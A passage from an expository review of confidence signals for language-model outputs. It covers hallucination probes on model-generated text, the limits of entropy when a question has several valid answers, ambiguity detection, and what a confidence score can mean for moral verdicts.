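In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) got much worse results on statements that models had generated. They started from a well-known dataset that fills templates with true facts and creates false statements by random substitution, such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion". A model would rarely write that sentence, so learning to recognize it as false does little to prepare for detecting real mistakes. In *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues had similarly found that probes trained on errors people had edited into text transferred poorly to errors models made themselves.

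A small neural-network probe on Llama 2 7B's best-performing layer classified 83% of the template statements correctly. Servedio and colleagues then replaced the random falsehoods with ones that the model found plausible, and accuracy fell to between 74% and 77%, depending on the training set. Finally, they sampled ten full-sentence answers per TriviaQA question and kept only the questions that the model answered correctly about half the time. One question produced both "Arthur was married to Guinevere" and "Lancelot was married to Guinevere". Probes trained and tested on about 5,000 of these statements averaged between 56% and 59% accuracy, where guessing gives about 50%. An older model, OPT-6.7B, did no better.

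Servedio and colleagues conclude that the earlier success does not carry over to model-generated text, but how the questions were selected probably matters as much as who wrote the sentences. With only half-right questions left, a probe gains almost nothing by detecting which questions are hard. When the team repeated a test from the original study without that selection, on 245 sentences that OPT-6.7B had written, the AUROC was 0.77, which supports this reading. Both models are old and small, so current ones may do better. But testing on half-right questions is much closer to choosing between two verdicts on one dilemma than computing a pooled AUROC is.

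### What a claim-level score leaves out

Suppose a model writes this paragraph:

> Nuclear power supplies most of France's electricity. A reactor at Chernobyl exploded in 1986, and three more melted down at Fukushima in 2009. Even a rich and careful country could not prevent disaster. The government should close its remaining reactors.

| Part of the paragraph | Can a claim-level detector score it? | Why |
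|---|---|---|
| France gets most of its electricity from nuclear power | Yes | Statistics settle it, and it is true |
| A reactor at Chernobyl exploded in 1986 | Yes | True |
| Three reactors melted down at Fukushima in 2009 | Yes | False, because it happened in 2011 |
| "Even a rich and careful country could not prevent disaster" | In part | Japan's wealth is checkable, but "careful" is an assessment |
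| "The government should close its remaining reactors" | No | No reference answer settles it |
| No mention of deaths from coal pollution | No | An omission has no words to score |
| Two accidents placed just before the recommendation | No | Emphasis belongs to the whole paragraph |

With the date corrected to 2011, a perfect detector would find no factual error in the paragraph. If the last sentence were instead "The government should build more reactors", the scores for Chernobyl and Fukushima would be exactly the same, because a token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it.

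Claim-level checks can help with judgment-laden outputs, because a recommendation that rests on a false claim is unreliable. A detector that caught an invented clinical trial would be useful to anyone reading medical advice. But the probe's 0.87 on HealthBench measures only how well it separates supported entities from made-up ones, not whether the advice suits the patient.

Averaging the claim scores would not measure the judgment that went into the page. If a leaflet gets ten facts about a medicine right and the dose wrong, 91% of its claims are true. Someone has to decide that the dose matters more than the year the medicine was approved, because the claim labels don't show how much each claim matters.

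Users could also misread how the methods handle opinions. Srey and colleagues used a model to split the texts and told it to leave out opinions, so a recommendation never gets a score. Obeso and colleagues' probe scores every token, but its training treats words outside a labelled entity as not hallucinated, so it learns to give the words of a typical recommendation a low hallucination score, whatever is recommended. A reader who sees "2009" highlighted and the final sentence left plain could easily assume that its recommendation had passed the same check.

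## What happens when a question has several valid answers?

Many questions that fall between trivia and recommendations have more than one right answer. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber et al., 2026) contrasts two questions about diabetes. "Which hormone do I lack if I have type 1 diabetes?" has one answer, insulin. "Which medication should I take for type 2 diabetes?" has several, including metformin, sulfonylureas and DPP-4 inhibitors. If a model names a different hormone each time it is asked, it doesn't know the answer, but it may name a different diabetes drug each time and still know the subject well. Most confidence signals give it a low score in both cases.

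### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

More knowledge could remove epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty, which exists because the right answers vary. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of a fair coin, where no amount of training data would justify predicting anything other than a 50% chance of heads.

Whether uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic depends on what information the model could get. Liang and colleagues describe two classes that overlap when only one feature is available and separate when a second is added, which turns aleatoric uncertainty into epistemic uncertainty. Similarly, if the patient in the drug question mentions which drugs they can't tolerate, some options drop out, though two or three may remain equally good.

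*The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) calls this two-way split too crude for language models, and later studies divide it further. But the simple split is enough to show mathematically why confidence signals become less reliable when a question has several valid answers.

### Splitting the uncertainty

Let p be the model's probability distribution over answers, after grouping answers with the same meaning, and let p∗ be the true distribution. For a trivia question, p∗ gives the right answer a probability of 1. For a question with two equally good answers, it gives each 0.5. Tomov and colleagues use this decomposition:

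CE(p∗, p) = H(p∗) + KL(p∗ ‖ p)

- **CE(p∗, p)** is the cross-entropy, −Σ p∗ log p, which they treat as the total uncertainty.
- **H(p∗)** is the entropy of the true distribution, which is the aleatoric part.
- **KL(p∗ ‖ p)** is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p∗ log(p∗ / p). It measures how far the model's distribution is from the true one and is zero only when they match. This is the epistemic part, or the model's error.

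A confidence signal should track the KL term. But software that uses the model has no access to p∗, so many signals use the entropy of the model's own answers, H(p), instead.

### Why entropy tracks error when one answer is right

With a single right answer y∗, H(p∗) is zero and the error reduces to −log p(y∗). If a model spreads its probability widely, it can't give much to any answer, including the right one. With two candidate answers and the maximum entropy of 0.69, each has a probability of 0.5, so the error must be 0.69. Tomov and colleagues proved more generally that if entropy is above some threshold, no answer can have a probability above some limit α, so the error is at least −log α.

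Low entropy gives a weaker guarantee, because a model can be sure of a wrong answer. Such mistakes must be rare if the model's average error is low and it is often confident. Suppose the average error is 0.3, and on 80% of questions the model gives one answer a probability of at least 0.9. A confident mistake leaves a probability of at most 0.1 for the correct answer, so its error is at least −log 0.1, or 2.30. At most 0.3 / (2.30 × 0.8), or about 16%, of the confident answers can therefore be wrong. This guarantee is of little use on a subject where the model has learned many misconceptions, because its average error there is high.

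### Why it stops tracking error when several answers are right

Two models are given a question with two candidate answers, A and B. One model splits its probability evenly, and the other gives A 99% and B 1%. The table shows each model's entropy and its error under three possible truths.

| Model's probabilities for A and B | Entropy | Error if A and B are equally right | Error if only A is right | Error if only B is right |
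|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 99/1 | 0.06 | 1.61 | 0.01 | 4.61 |

If only A is right, the 50/50 model has both higher entropy and higher error than the 99/1 model, so entropy correctly signals which model is worse. If both answers are equally right, the 50/50 model matches the truth despite having the maximum entropy, while the 99/1 model has low entropy and an error of 1.61.

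No formula that uses only the model's output distribution can fix this. Tomov and colleagues proved that for any distribution p over K answers, the error can be zero or at least log K, depending on the true distribution. If the true distribution equals p, the error is zero. If the only right answer is the one the model considers least likely, p gives that answer a probability of at most 1/K, so the error is at least log K. The model's output is the same in both cases, so any score computed from it is also the same, including semantic entropy, the probability of the top answer, and agreement among samples.

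The result shows only that entropy isn't guaranteed to predict error. Entropy can still predict error on a dataset where most questions have one right answer.

Running several models doesn't solve the problem either. Ensemble methods measure how much models disagree, using mutual information:

MI = H(average of the models' distributions) − average of the models' entropies

Suppose one model is certain of A and another is certain of B. Each has an entropy of zero and their average is 50/50, so mutual information (MI) is at its maximum of 0.69. But if both answers are equally valid, the 50/50 average is exactly correct.

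The theorem does not cover probes. A hidden state contains information about both the question and the likely answers, and wording such as "name one river" shows that several answers are acceptable. A probe could in principle use this information, so only experiments can show how well probes perform.

### The experiment

To measure error directly, Tomov and colleagues needed questions with a known p∗. They started with two existing datasets: MAQA, whose questions have lists of correct answers, and AmbigQA, many of whose questions have more than one reading. They counted how often each accepted answer appeared in English Wikipedia together with keywords from the question, and used another model to check that the text stated the fact. For "What is the name of one princess in Frozen?" they counted 188 mentions for Elsa and 91 for Anna, so p∗ is 0.67 for Elsa and 0.33 for Anna. The new datasets,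 MAQA∗ and AmbigQA∗, have 468 and 2,553 questions. TriviaQA served as the single-answer comparison.

They estimated p from 30 sampled answers per question and trained probes to predict the KL error from the hidden state at the prompt's last token. The score is the probability that, of two questions with different errors, the one with the larger error gets the higher uncertainty. It is interpreted like AUROC, with 0.5 as chance level.

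| Base model | Signal | TriviaQA | MAQA∗ | AmbigQA∗ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Semantic entropy | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Linear probe | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Semantic entropy | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Linear probe | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | Semantic entropy | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | Linear probe | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.59 |

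Semantic entropy lost most of its usefulness on MAQA∗ and somewhat less on AmbigQA∗, where a considerable share of the questions have one answer with nearly all the true probability. The score for disagreement among the three base models fell from 0.85 on TriviaQA to 0.51 on MAQA∗ and 0.58 on AmbigQA∗. Iterative prompting, which checks whether a model changes its answer after seeing a wrong one in the prompt, was designed for questions with several answers, but its score for Llama still fell from 0.80 to 0.53 and 0.60 on the same datasets.

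The signals did worse as the true probability was spread more evenly across answers. Where it was spread most evenly, many signals were negatively correlated with error, as in the two-model example. The same entropy score can therefore reflect ignorance on one question and good knowledge on another, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

Tomov and colleagues conclude that probes also fail, but the evidence for this is weaker. The linear probes did poorly even on TriviaQA, so their scores had less room to fall, and Qwen's score did not fall at all on MAQA∗. When the researchers instead trained probes to sort questions into low and high error, AUROC was between 0.74 and 0.83 on TriviaQA and between 0.64 and 0.71 on the other two datasets, which is a clear drop but still above chance.

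Larger models made the problem worse for semantic entropy. Its score rose from 0.78 to 0.93 on TriviaQA between the 1-billion and 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 models, but fell from 0.69 to 0.52 on MAQA∗. Small models tend to give scattered answers when they don't know any, so their entropy reflects ignorance. Larger models come closer to the true distribution of answers, so more of their entropy reflects the variety of valid answers. If the trend continues, trivia results will become an even poorer guide to how the signal works on questions with several valid answers.

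On most questions, chat models gave the same answer in nearly every sample, even when several answers were valid. This increased their error, measured by KL, and left little variation for semantic entropy to measure. On TriviaQA, semantic entropy scored 0.76 for the chat version of Gemma 3 12B and 0.91 for the base version.

### Is Wikipedia frequency the right target?

These scores depend on treating Wikipedia counts as the true distribution, p∗. Tomov and colleagues argue that an ideal language model would converge to the distribution of its training text, so p∗ should come from that text. They cite earlier findings that models do better on facts that appear often in their training data, and that models' answer probabilities correlate with how often those facts appear.

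The poor results are not specific to counts taken from Wikipedia. Two other text collections, RedPajama and the Pile, gave similar distributions. With Gemma 3 12B, semantic entropy scored 0.55, 0.55 and 0.53 on MAQA∗ under the three sources. Allowing for error in the counts lowered the scores further, to 0.50 in the most cautious version.

But these checks only show that the counts are stable. Wikipedia may mention Elsa twice as often as Anna because she is more prominent, yet a model that names each half the time has made no mistake. For the diabetes question, how often people write about a drug is a poor guide to how often a doctor should recommend it. Tomov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown models would approach these frequencies even with unlimited data.

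The datasets supply the list of accepted answers, and frequency determines only how much weight each one gets. The theorem holds for any p∗, so it would still hold under a better way of setting the weights. Better weights would change the measured error on each question, and therefore the scores in the experiment.

The more serious objection is that KL counts some harmless behaviour as error. A model that gives Elsa 99% and Anna 1% on the Frozen question has a KL error of about 0.89, the same as if it gave the right answer to a trivia question a probability of only 41%. Yet it almost never answers the Frozen question wrongly, and someone who wants one correct answer has no reason to care that it rarely says Anna.

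### Varied answers and vague questions

Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, avoid this objection by marking any valid answer as correct. They also separate two kinds of question that people often call "ambiguous". A clear question can have several valid answers, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." An underspecified question leaves out information needed to answer it, so the sensible response is to ask the user for it.

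Researchers built 539 sets of three related questions: one with a single answer, one with several valid answers, and one too vague to answer. GPT-5 rewrote the questions and people checked them. The researchers then tested 16 confidence signals on five models, including Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1, but did not test probes. For the vague questions, only a request for clarification counted as correct.

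The score measures how much accuracy improves when software withholds its most uncertain outputs. It is 0 for withholding at random and 1 for withholding in a perfect order.

| Signal | One answer | Several valid answers | One-answer and vague questions mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
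| Verbalized confidence | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.42 |

All 16 signals did worse once a question had several valid answers, so the problem doesn't depend on KL or Wikipedia. But the drop was much smaller than the one Tomov and colleagues found on MAQA∗, and most signals remained useful. Verbalized confidence varied widely around its average, collapsing for Llama 3.3 70B but remaining competitive for GPT-4.1.

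Correct outputs had higher uncertainty scores when a question had several valid answers, because the model divided its probability among them, as it did in the ordinary passages from the idiom study. For example, if a model asked to name a desert animal splits its probability equally among ten real ones, an uncertainty score based on −log p is log 10, or about 2.30, even though every answer is correct.

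Vague questions caused the opposite failure. The models almost never asked for clarification. They chose one interpretation and answered confidently, so their uncertainty scores were lower than on questions they had simply got wrong.

No single cut-off can correct both failures. Raising it so that software stops rejecting varied but valid answers also makes the software accept a larger number of confident answers to vague questions. Requests for advice often have both problems, because the user has left out relevant facts and more than one option would be reasonable even with those facts.

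Goloburda and colleagues suggest replacing the single score with separate estimates of missing knowledge, varied answers and ambiguous input. *From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure ambiguity separately. Earlier methods have a model list several clarified versions of a question, answer each one, and compare the answers. This can hide ambiguity when the model knows the answer to only one version and repeats it for the others. It can also exaggerate ambiguity when two wordings of the same question produce different answers.

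Nahum and colleagues have a model list possible interpretations of a question instead of answers to it. For "When did the series The Office end?", the interpretations include the British and American versions of the show. Their method then groups equivalent interpretations and computes the entropy over the groups. The best version detected ambiguity with an average AUROC of 0.63 across three benchmarks, slightly above the 0.61 for methods that use answers, and generated 4 to 26 times fewer tokens. The method does not cover clear questions with several valid answers, because they have only one interpretation.

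### Can a probe detect ambiguity?

In *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) averaged the hidden states over each question and trained linear probes to separate ambiguous questions from clear ones. The probes were 91% to 97% accurate across three models and two datasets. For Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, much of the signal came from one number in each model's hidden state, and for Llama 3.1 8B it came from three. The same numbers mattered on both datasets. Changing the three in Llama made it decline or ask for clarification on 52% of the ambiguous AmbigQA questions it had previously answered directly.

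Scores were even higher on medical questions. Liu, Li and colleagues (*Mind the Ambiguity*, 2026) had GPT-4o make clear exam questions vague by removing clinical details, using broader terms, or adding mild contradictions. A linear probe at the end of the prompt separated the two versions with an AUROC of 0.89 to 1.00 across four models and three datasets, compared with 0.45 to 0.62 for semantic entropy.

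Both experiments compare a question with a rewritten version of itself, and rewriting changes more than how ambiguous the question is. In AmbigQA, "Who won MVP at the All-Star game 2018?" becomes clear when someone adds "NBA", so clear versions tend to contain more detail. In the medical data, exam authors wrote the clear versions and GPT-4o wrote the vague ones. A probe could learn to detect added detail or GPT-4o's style instead of ambiguity. It would then score well here but fail on vague questions that people write themselves.

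Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, raise this concern about the probes from Zhang and colleagues. Those probes reach nearly full accuracy within the first five layers, which is more consistent with detecting wording than meaning. Zhang and colleagues ran a useful check in which their detectors classified 89% to 99% of 1,000 TriviaQA questions as clear. But trivia questions are usually detailed, so a detector that responded only to detail would also classify them as clear.

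Staliūnaitė and colleagues used AmbigQA's labels for ambiguous and unambiguous questions, without pairing each question with its rewrite. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B's hidden states reached AUROCs of 0.71 and 0.73 at two layers, while semantic entropy and the other output-based signals scored about 0.54. These figures are a more realistic estimate of how well a probe detects ambiguity in natural questions, and the probes still did much better than the output-based signals. On a small set of yes/no questions with conflicting evidence, however, probes at the same two layers scored only 0.49 and 0.60.

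The strongest evidence that hidden states contain information beyond the output distribution comes from Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*. They studied ordinary text one token at a time. "Vänern is the largest lake in" has essentially one continuation, while "Vänern is" has many, and a small model may be uncertain after either. The true distribution is unknown for arbitrary text, so they used a larger model as a substitute. When LLaMA 7B was uncertain about a token, they labelled its uncertainty epistemic if LLaMA 65B was nearly certain and aleatoric if LLaMA 65B was also uncertain.

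Linear probes on the smaller model's hidden states predicted these labels with an AUROC above 0.9. Probes trained on Wikipedia articles scored above 0.8 on code. Ahdritz and colleagues compared tokens on which the smaller model had similar entropy and balanced the words just before them, so neither entropy nor the previous word could explain the result. They also used Wikipedia articles created after the models' training data ended.

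The larger model is an imperfect substitute for the truth, though. If neither model has learned a fact, the method mislabels the resulting uncertainty as aleatoric. The experiment also left out tokens on which the larger model was only moderately uncertain, which made the task easier. Still, the result shows that the theorem's limit on output distributions does not automatically apply to probes.

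### Detecting ambiguity and detecting errors

Knowing whether a question is ambiguous can help software interpret a confidence signal. When Staliūnaitė and colleagues sorted questions by predicted ambiguity, semantic entropy tracked the error rate closely on the clear questions but only weakly on the ambiguous ones. So they trained one error predictor for each kind of question and weighted the two by the predicted ambiguity. For Qwen3-14B on AmbigQA, this raised semantic entropy's score from 0.42 to 0.51, on the scale used in the table from Goloburda and colleagues. The same method raised the score for all the output-based signals combined only from 0.56 to 0.57.

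It is unclear how much of this gain comes from ambiguity. On TriviaQA, semantic entropy's performance rose from 0.64 to 0.76 with predicted ambiguity, but only to 0.67 with a Qwen model's yes/no labels, which were used to train the ambiguity predictor. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that a continuous score is more informative than a yes/no label. The predicted score may also carry other information about which questions the answering model gets wrong.

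Asking for clarification can improve answers more directly. In the medical study, software replaced each vague question that the probe flagged with its clear original, as if the user had supplied the missing details. Accuracy rose by 9.5 percentage points on average. But every question in this test was vague, so always asking for clarification would have done at least as well, and the test could not measure how often the probe would flag clear questions.

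An ambiguity probe also can't replace a correctness probe. In *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026) used probes trained on 1,000 AmbigQA ambiguity labels to predict whether models answered difficult science questions correctly. With Llama 3.1 8B and hidden states from after the answer, these probes had an AUROC of 0.56 on the MMLU-Pro benchmark and 0.44 on GPQA, compared with 0.74 and 0.69 for probes trained on correctness labels from easy questions. The ambiguity probes were often better calibrated, probably because they gave lower scores overall and the models often answered incorrectly.

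On the diabetes question, an ambiguity probe could therefore show that it is not a problem for a model to name different drugs, but it would not detect when the model recommends a drug that treats some other disease.

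## What could confidence mean for a contested or value-laden answer?

A medical reference can at least list acceptable drugs for the diabetes question, but many moral questions have no such list of acceptable answers. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) uses a case in which a criminal gang is holding hostages at an unknown location, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. The model has to choose whether to kill the leader.

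Suppose a model refuses, and a probe on its hidden states returns 0.95. If the probe were calibrated on trivia, about 95 in 100 trivia answers with that score would match the answer key. In the hostage case, the score could mean at least four things.

### Four readings of one score

| Reading | What 0.95 would mean for the refusal | What could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Refusing is very probably the right thing to do | A moral fact, if there is one, but nobody can look it up |
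| Agreement | About 95% of some group would also refuse | A survey of that group |
| Repeatability | The model would refuse again in about 95 of 100 attempts | More samples |
| Training | Refusing is very probably what the developer trained the model to do | The developer's policy, if it covers the case |

On easy trivia, the four readings usually coincide. Canberra is the capital of Australia, informed people agree that it is, a good model names it every time, and the model's developer wants it to.

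These meanings of confidence give different results in the hostage case. Suppose the model refuses in 57 of 60 samples, 55% of people in a survey would kill the leader, and the developer wants the model to set out the considerations without choosing. The score of 0.95 is then exactly right as a measure of how often the model repeats its answer. It is far too high as an estimate of agreement, since only 45% of people would refuse, and wrong as an estimate of whether the model answered as the developer intended, because the developer wanted no verdict. None of this establishes whether refusing is correct.

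The training reading also depends on how the developer wants the model to handle moral dilemmas, which varies between developers. Sauter and Schirmer describe three policies: declining to answer, applying rules consistently, and weighing circumstances much as people do. A score that tracked the developer's policy would help find outputs that depart from it, but would mislead a user who read the score as moral confidence.

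### What the score could be right about

Moral realists hold that some verdicts are correct whatever anyone thinks of them. On this view, a confidence of 0.95 could be a calibrated probability in the ordinary sense, and we would lack only an answer key to check it against. Agreement may be evidence of correctness, but a majority can be wrong, as majorities have been about slavery. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) write in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* that correctness is "undefined" in normative judgment. A realist would reply that correctness is defined, but that whoever scores the model has no access to the correct verdicts.

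Relativists hold that a verdict is correct only relative to a moral framework, such as that of a culture or religion, so a confidence score is incomplete until someone names the framework. This differs from the agreement reading because members of a community can misapply their own standards. Experts in the chosen framework could label at least some verdicts as correct or incorrect.

Pluralists think there are several basic values, such as saving lives and not killing, with no common scale for trading them off. Some dilemmas may then have two defensible verdicts and no best one. If the score measures whether a verdict is defensible, then 0.95 could be the right score for both killing to save lives and refusing to kill, even though the probabilities of two competing trivia answers can't add up to more than 1. A probe fitted on questions with one right answer has had no such cases in its training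 data. It could still help catch verdicts that no reasonable weighing of values supports.

### From hesitant models to decisive ones

Much of the evidence comes from MoralChoice, a dataset that Scherrer and colleagues released in 2023. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) describes its 687 clear scenarios and 680 ambiguous ones. In the clear scenarios, one action is obviously preferable, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run. In the ambiguous ones, both actions break some moral rule, as when a relative asks for help with an assisted suicide.

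The models of 2023 often gave probabilities close to 50/50 on the ambiguous scenarios, which looked sensible because people find those scenarios hard to decide.

Sauter and Schirmer found that this had largely changed. They gave 22 models 302 of the ambiguous scenarios, asking each question ten times in every combination of three formats and two option orders, for 60 samples per scenario. A model's probability for an action is roughly the share of those samples in which it chose that action. In 19 of the 22 models, the median probability of the rule-breaking action was below 0.5. Most models' probabilities clustered near 0 or 1, particularly those of newer and larger models.

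An average can hide this, because a model that is at 0.5 on every scenario and one that is at 0 on half of them and 1 on the rest both average 0.5. So the researchers also measured the share of scenarios on which a model's probability was between 0.4 and 0.6. It was 17% for models with fewer than 10 billion parameters and 6.5% for those with more than 100 billion, though the larger group includes only two models, both from DeepSeek, because the sizes of the closed models are not public. Closed models were similarly decisive, at 6%.

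Nothing indicates that the dilemmas became easier in the meantime. Sauter and Schirmer suggest that training on human preferences penalizes non-committal answers. Their comparison can't isolate that cause, but three of their models, which share a Mistral base and differ in later training, changed their verdicts at different rates. If they are right, a probability near 1 partly reflects how the developer trained the model to answer, which is closest to the training reading.

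### Do decisive models give stable verdicts?

Sauter and Schirmer then changed the circumstances of each dilemma. One version of the hostage case adds that killing the leader could prevent further deaths and crimes, another describes the hostages' screams, and a third makes the hostages "your family". Nearly every model moved towards breaking the rule, typically by 5 to 15 percentage points.

Models that followed the rules more firmly were no more resistant. When the added text spelled out the consequences, the line that best fitted the 22 models was

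P(after) = 1.07 × P(before) + 0.07

Here P is a model's average probability of breaking the rule. The line takes P from 30% to 39% for one model and from 45% to 55% for a less rule-bound model, a nearly equal shift. Models with many near-even probabilities reversed their verdicts more often, as expected. But DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 were decisive on the original scenarios and still reversed many verdicts when the emotional details or consequences changed.

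Such a reversal is not necessarily a fault. Many people think they owe more to their family than to strangers, so the model may be reversing its answer for a moral reason. A better test of stability keeps the moral content fixed.

van Nuenen and Sachdeva attempted this with 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models assigned blame to the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or declined to give a verdict. The researchers then made minor edits, such as changing the weather, and retold the story from a different point of view. On 100 of the original posts, they also changed how they asked for the verdict. Two reviewers checked 100 of the altered stories and agreed that all of them kept the central conflict.

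| Model | Three identical runs disagree | Minor edits | New point of view | Explanation before verdict | Instructions moved to system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 4% | 7% | 17% | 21% | 39% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6% | 7% | 23% | 13% | 11% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13% | 8% | 27% | 27% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 10% | 8% | 30% | 30% | 21% |

The first column counts any disagreement among three runs, and the others give the share of verdicts that changed. GPT-4.1 was the most repeatable model, and its verdicts also changed least when the point of view did. But moving the same instructions from the user's message to the system prompt, where developers usually put standing instructions, changed 39% of its verdicts, the most of any model. Asking a model the same thing many times can therefore make its verdict look much firmer than it is. Some of the point-of-view changes may be due to the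 instructions, which the researchers also adapted to each version of the story.

Within a single model, repeatability was still informative. The researchers sampled 15 verdicts per post on 200 posts and computed their entropy, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. They used 14 of the samples to predict whether the remaining verdict would change when the text did. The correlation ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek. At an entropy of 0.05 (a split of about 98 to 2 between two verdicts), the fitted chance of a change was 15% to 25%, depending on the model. At 0.4 (about 65 to 35), it was 35% to 55%. This is a success for a confidence signal on judgment-laden outputs, though the signal predicts only whether a verdict will last when the text changes.

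Merely asking for a verdict affects how a model responds. When the researchers supplied only the story, with no instructions, 21% of the responses to unmodified posts contained no clear verdict, and the share that blamed the narrator dropped from 38% to 9%. These figures are rough, because another model sorted the free-form responses into categories, and two people doing the same task agreed on only 66% of them. Still, a model may have a high confidence score for a forced verdict that it would not have volunteered.

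### Irrelevant stories and thinking modes

The largest reported shift comes from Shaw and colleagues, who put short, unrelated emotional stories before moral scenarios, such as one about a bad smell or a pleasant picnic. In the clear MoralChoice scenarios, unpleasant stories lowered one model's probability of following the moral rule by more than 30 percentage points on average.

That model was Llama-3.2-3B, which is very small. Pleasant and neutral stories also lowered its probability, so much of the drop seems to come from the extra text in the prompt. Unpleasant stories lowered the probability by at most a little over 10 points more than neutral ones did. GPT-4.1 was the only large model in the study, and many of its shifts were not statistically significant. The result is more a warning about small models than evidence that current large models change a third of their verdicts after reading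 an unpleasant story.

Newer models look steadier in Madur (2026), *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*. Madur gave 100 scenarios to five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, first with reasoning off or at its minimum and then with it turned up. Turning up reasoning changed between 1% and 9% of majority verdicts, depending on the model. Rewording a scenario also rarely mattered, though the study included only ten pairs of rewordings.

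On most of these scenarios, all five models gave the same verdict without extended reasoning. On the other 21, an average of 5.4 of the 10 possible pairs of models agreed. With reasoning turned up, the average rose to 6.7, but the increase would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons Madur made. Claude used an average of 33 reasoning tokens per answer, compared with 2,639 for Qwen3.5, so Claude may have changed few of its verdicts just because it hardly reasoned.

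The models also named the ethical theory behind each verdict, such as utilitarianism. Reasoning changed the named theory in 9% to 19% of scenarios, and in every model it changed the theory more often than the verdict. A confidence score for the verdict alone would not reflect these changes, although someone asking for advice may care about the reasons as much as the verdict.

In the trolley problem, where pulling a lever kills one worker to save five, all five models approved of pulling the lever and called their reasoning utilitarian. Claude rated its confidence 3 out of 5, while GPT-5.5 rated its confidence 5 out of 5. Nobody can say which is better calibrated without settling the dilemma or choosing another of the four readings. Madur adds that such cases were almost certainly in the models' training data and that the models may have memorized the usual answer. If so, confidence on the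 trolley problem could be much like confidence on an idiom, even though the question appears to call for moral judgment.

Longer reasoning doesn't reliably produce stable verdicts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested four reasoning models and found that 19% of their verdicts still changed when the question was asked differently. When a model checked or reconsidered its conclusion in its written reasoning under all three ways of asking, the three verdicts agreed 38% of the time, compared with 76% when it never did. This checking seems to occur on the dilemmas that are hardest to decide, so it could be a useful sign that a verdict is fragile, though it probably doesn't cause the instability.

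Decisiveness and stability are thus partly related within a model, because the dilemmas that produce mixed verdicts are also the ones whose verdicts change most easily. But the relationship is too weak to assume that a decisive model is a stable one.

### Agreement with people

A stable verdict can also be one that most people reject. Sauter and Schirmer asked 132 people about 20 of their scenarios and classified each scenario by whether the responses were mostly for the rule-breaking action, mostly against it, or divided. They then classified the scenarios in the same way using each model's probabilities. GPT-4o-mini, the model that agreed with people most often, matched the human classification on 65% of the scenarios.

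People were much more divided than the strongest models. On 60% of the scenarios, between 30% and 70% of respondents chose the rule-breaking action. The Claude 4.5 and GPT models gave that action a probability in the same range on at most 20% of the scenarios. The researchers call this overconfidence, which is correct under the agreement reading. If 55% of people would kill the gang's leader and a model gives that action a probability of 5%, its cross-entropy against the survey is 1.67, compared with 0.69 for a model at 50%. Under the repeatability reading, the 5% may be accurate.

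A model can also be as undecided as people overall and still differ from them on individual scenarios. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B had about as many middling probabilities as the survey did, but these were mostly noise. The models fell in the same class as people on only 30% to 35% of the scenarios, about what random guessing among three classes would give. A different group of respondents might have given different shares, since 86% of those surveyed were culturally European and 71% were under 35.

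*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) found a similar pattern when models had to allocate organs. Models can seem aligned with people in clear cases but diverge sharply from them in contested ones. Comparing majority verdicts can hide this divergence, so *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compares the shares of acceptable and unacceptable verdicts on each dilemma. If 55% of people find an action acceptable and a model always does, the majority verdicts match but the shares differ by 45 points.

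A signal can also track how much people disagree without being a good guide to correctness. *Human-Alignment and Calibration of Inference-Time Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) found nine measures, all based on the entropy of a model's output probabilities, that correlated strongly with how divided groups of people were on multiple-choice questions. On the MMLU exam, which has an answer key, the same measures were only weakly calibrated.

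### Decoding a value and decoding confidence

Hidden states contain information about morality. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, looked for the five concerns that psychology's moral foundations theory treats as basic: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They used about 200 short scenarios per foundation to compute a direction for each foundation at every layer, taking a difference of averages as the simplest correctness probes do.

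They then projected Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation onto these directions. The researchers had not used those labels to find the directions. In seven base models, each direction separated posts about its foundation from a comparison set with an AUROC above 0.55. That is a low threshold, and the figures come from whichever layer separated the posts best. The evidence from intervention is stronger. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, adding the foundation's direction to the hidden state changed the model's responses to a moral questionnaire in proportion to the amount added.

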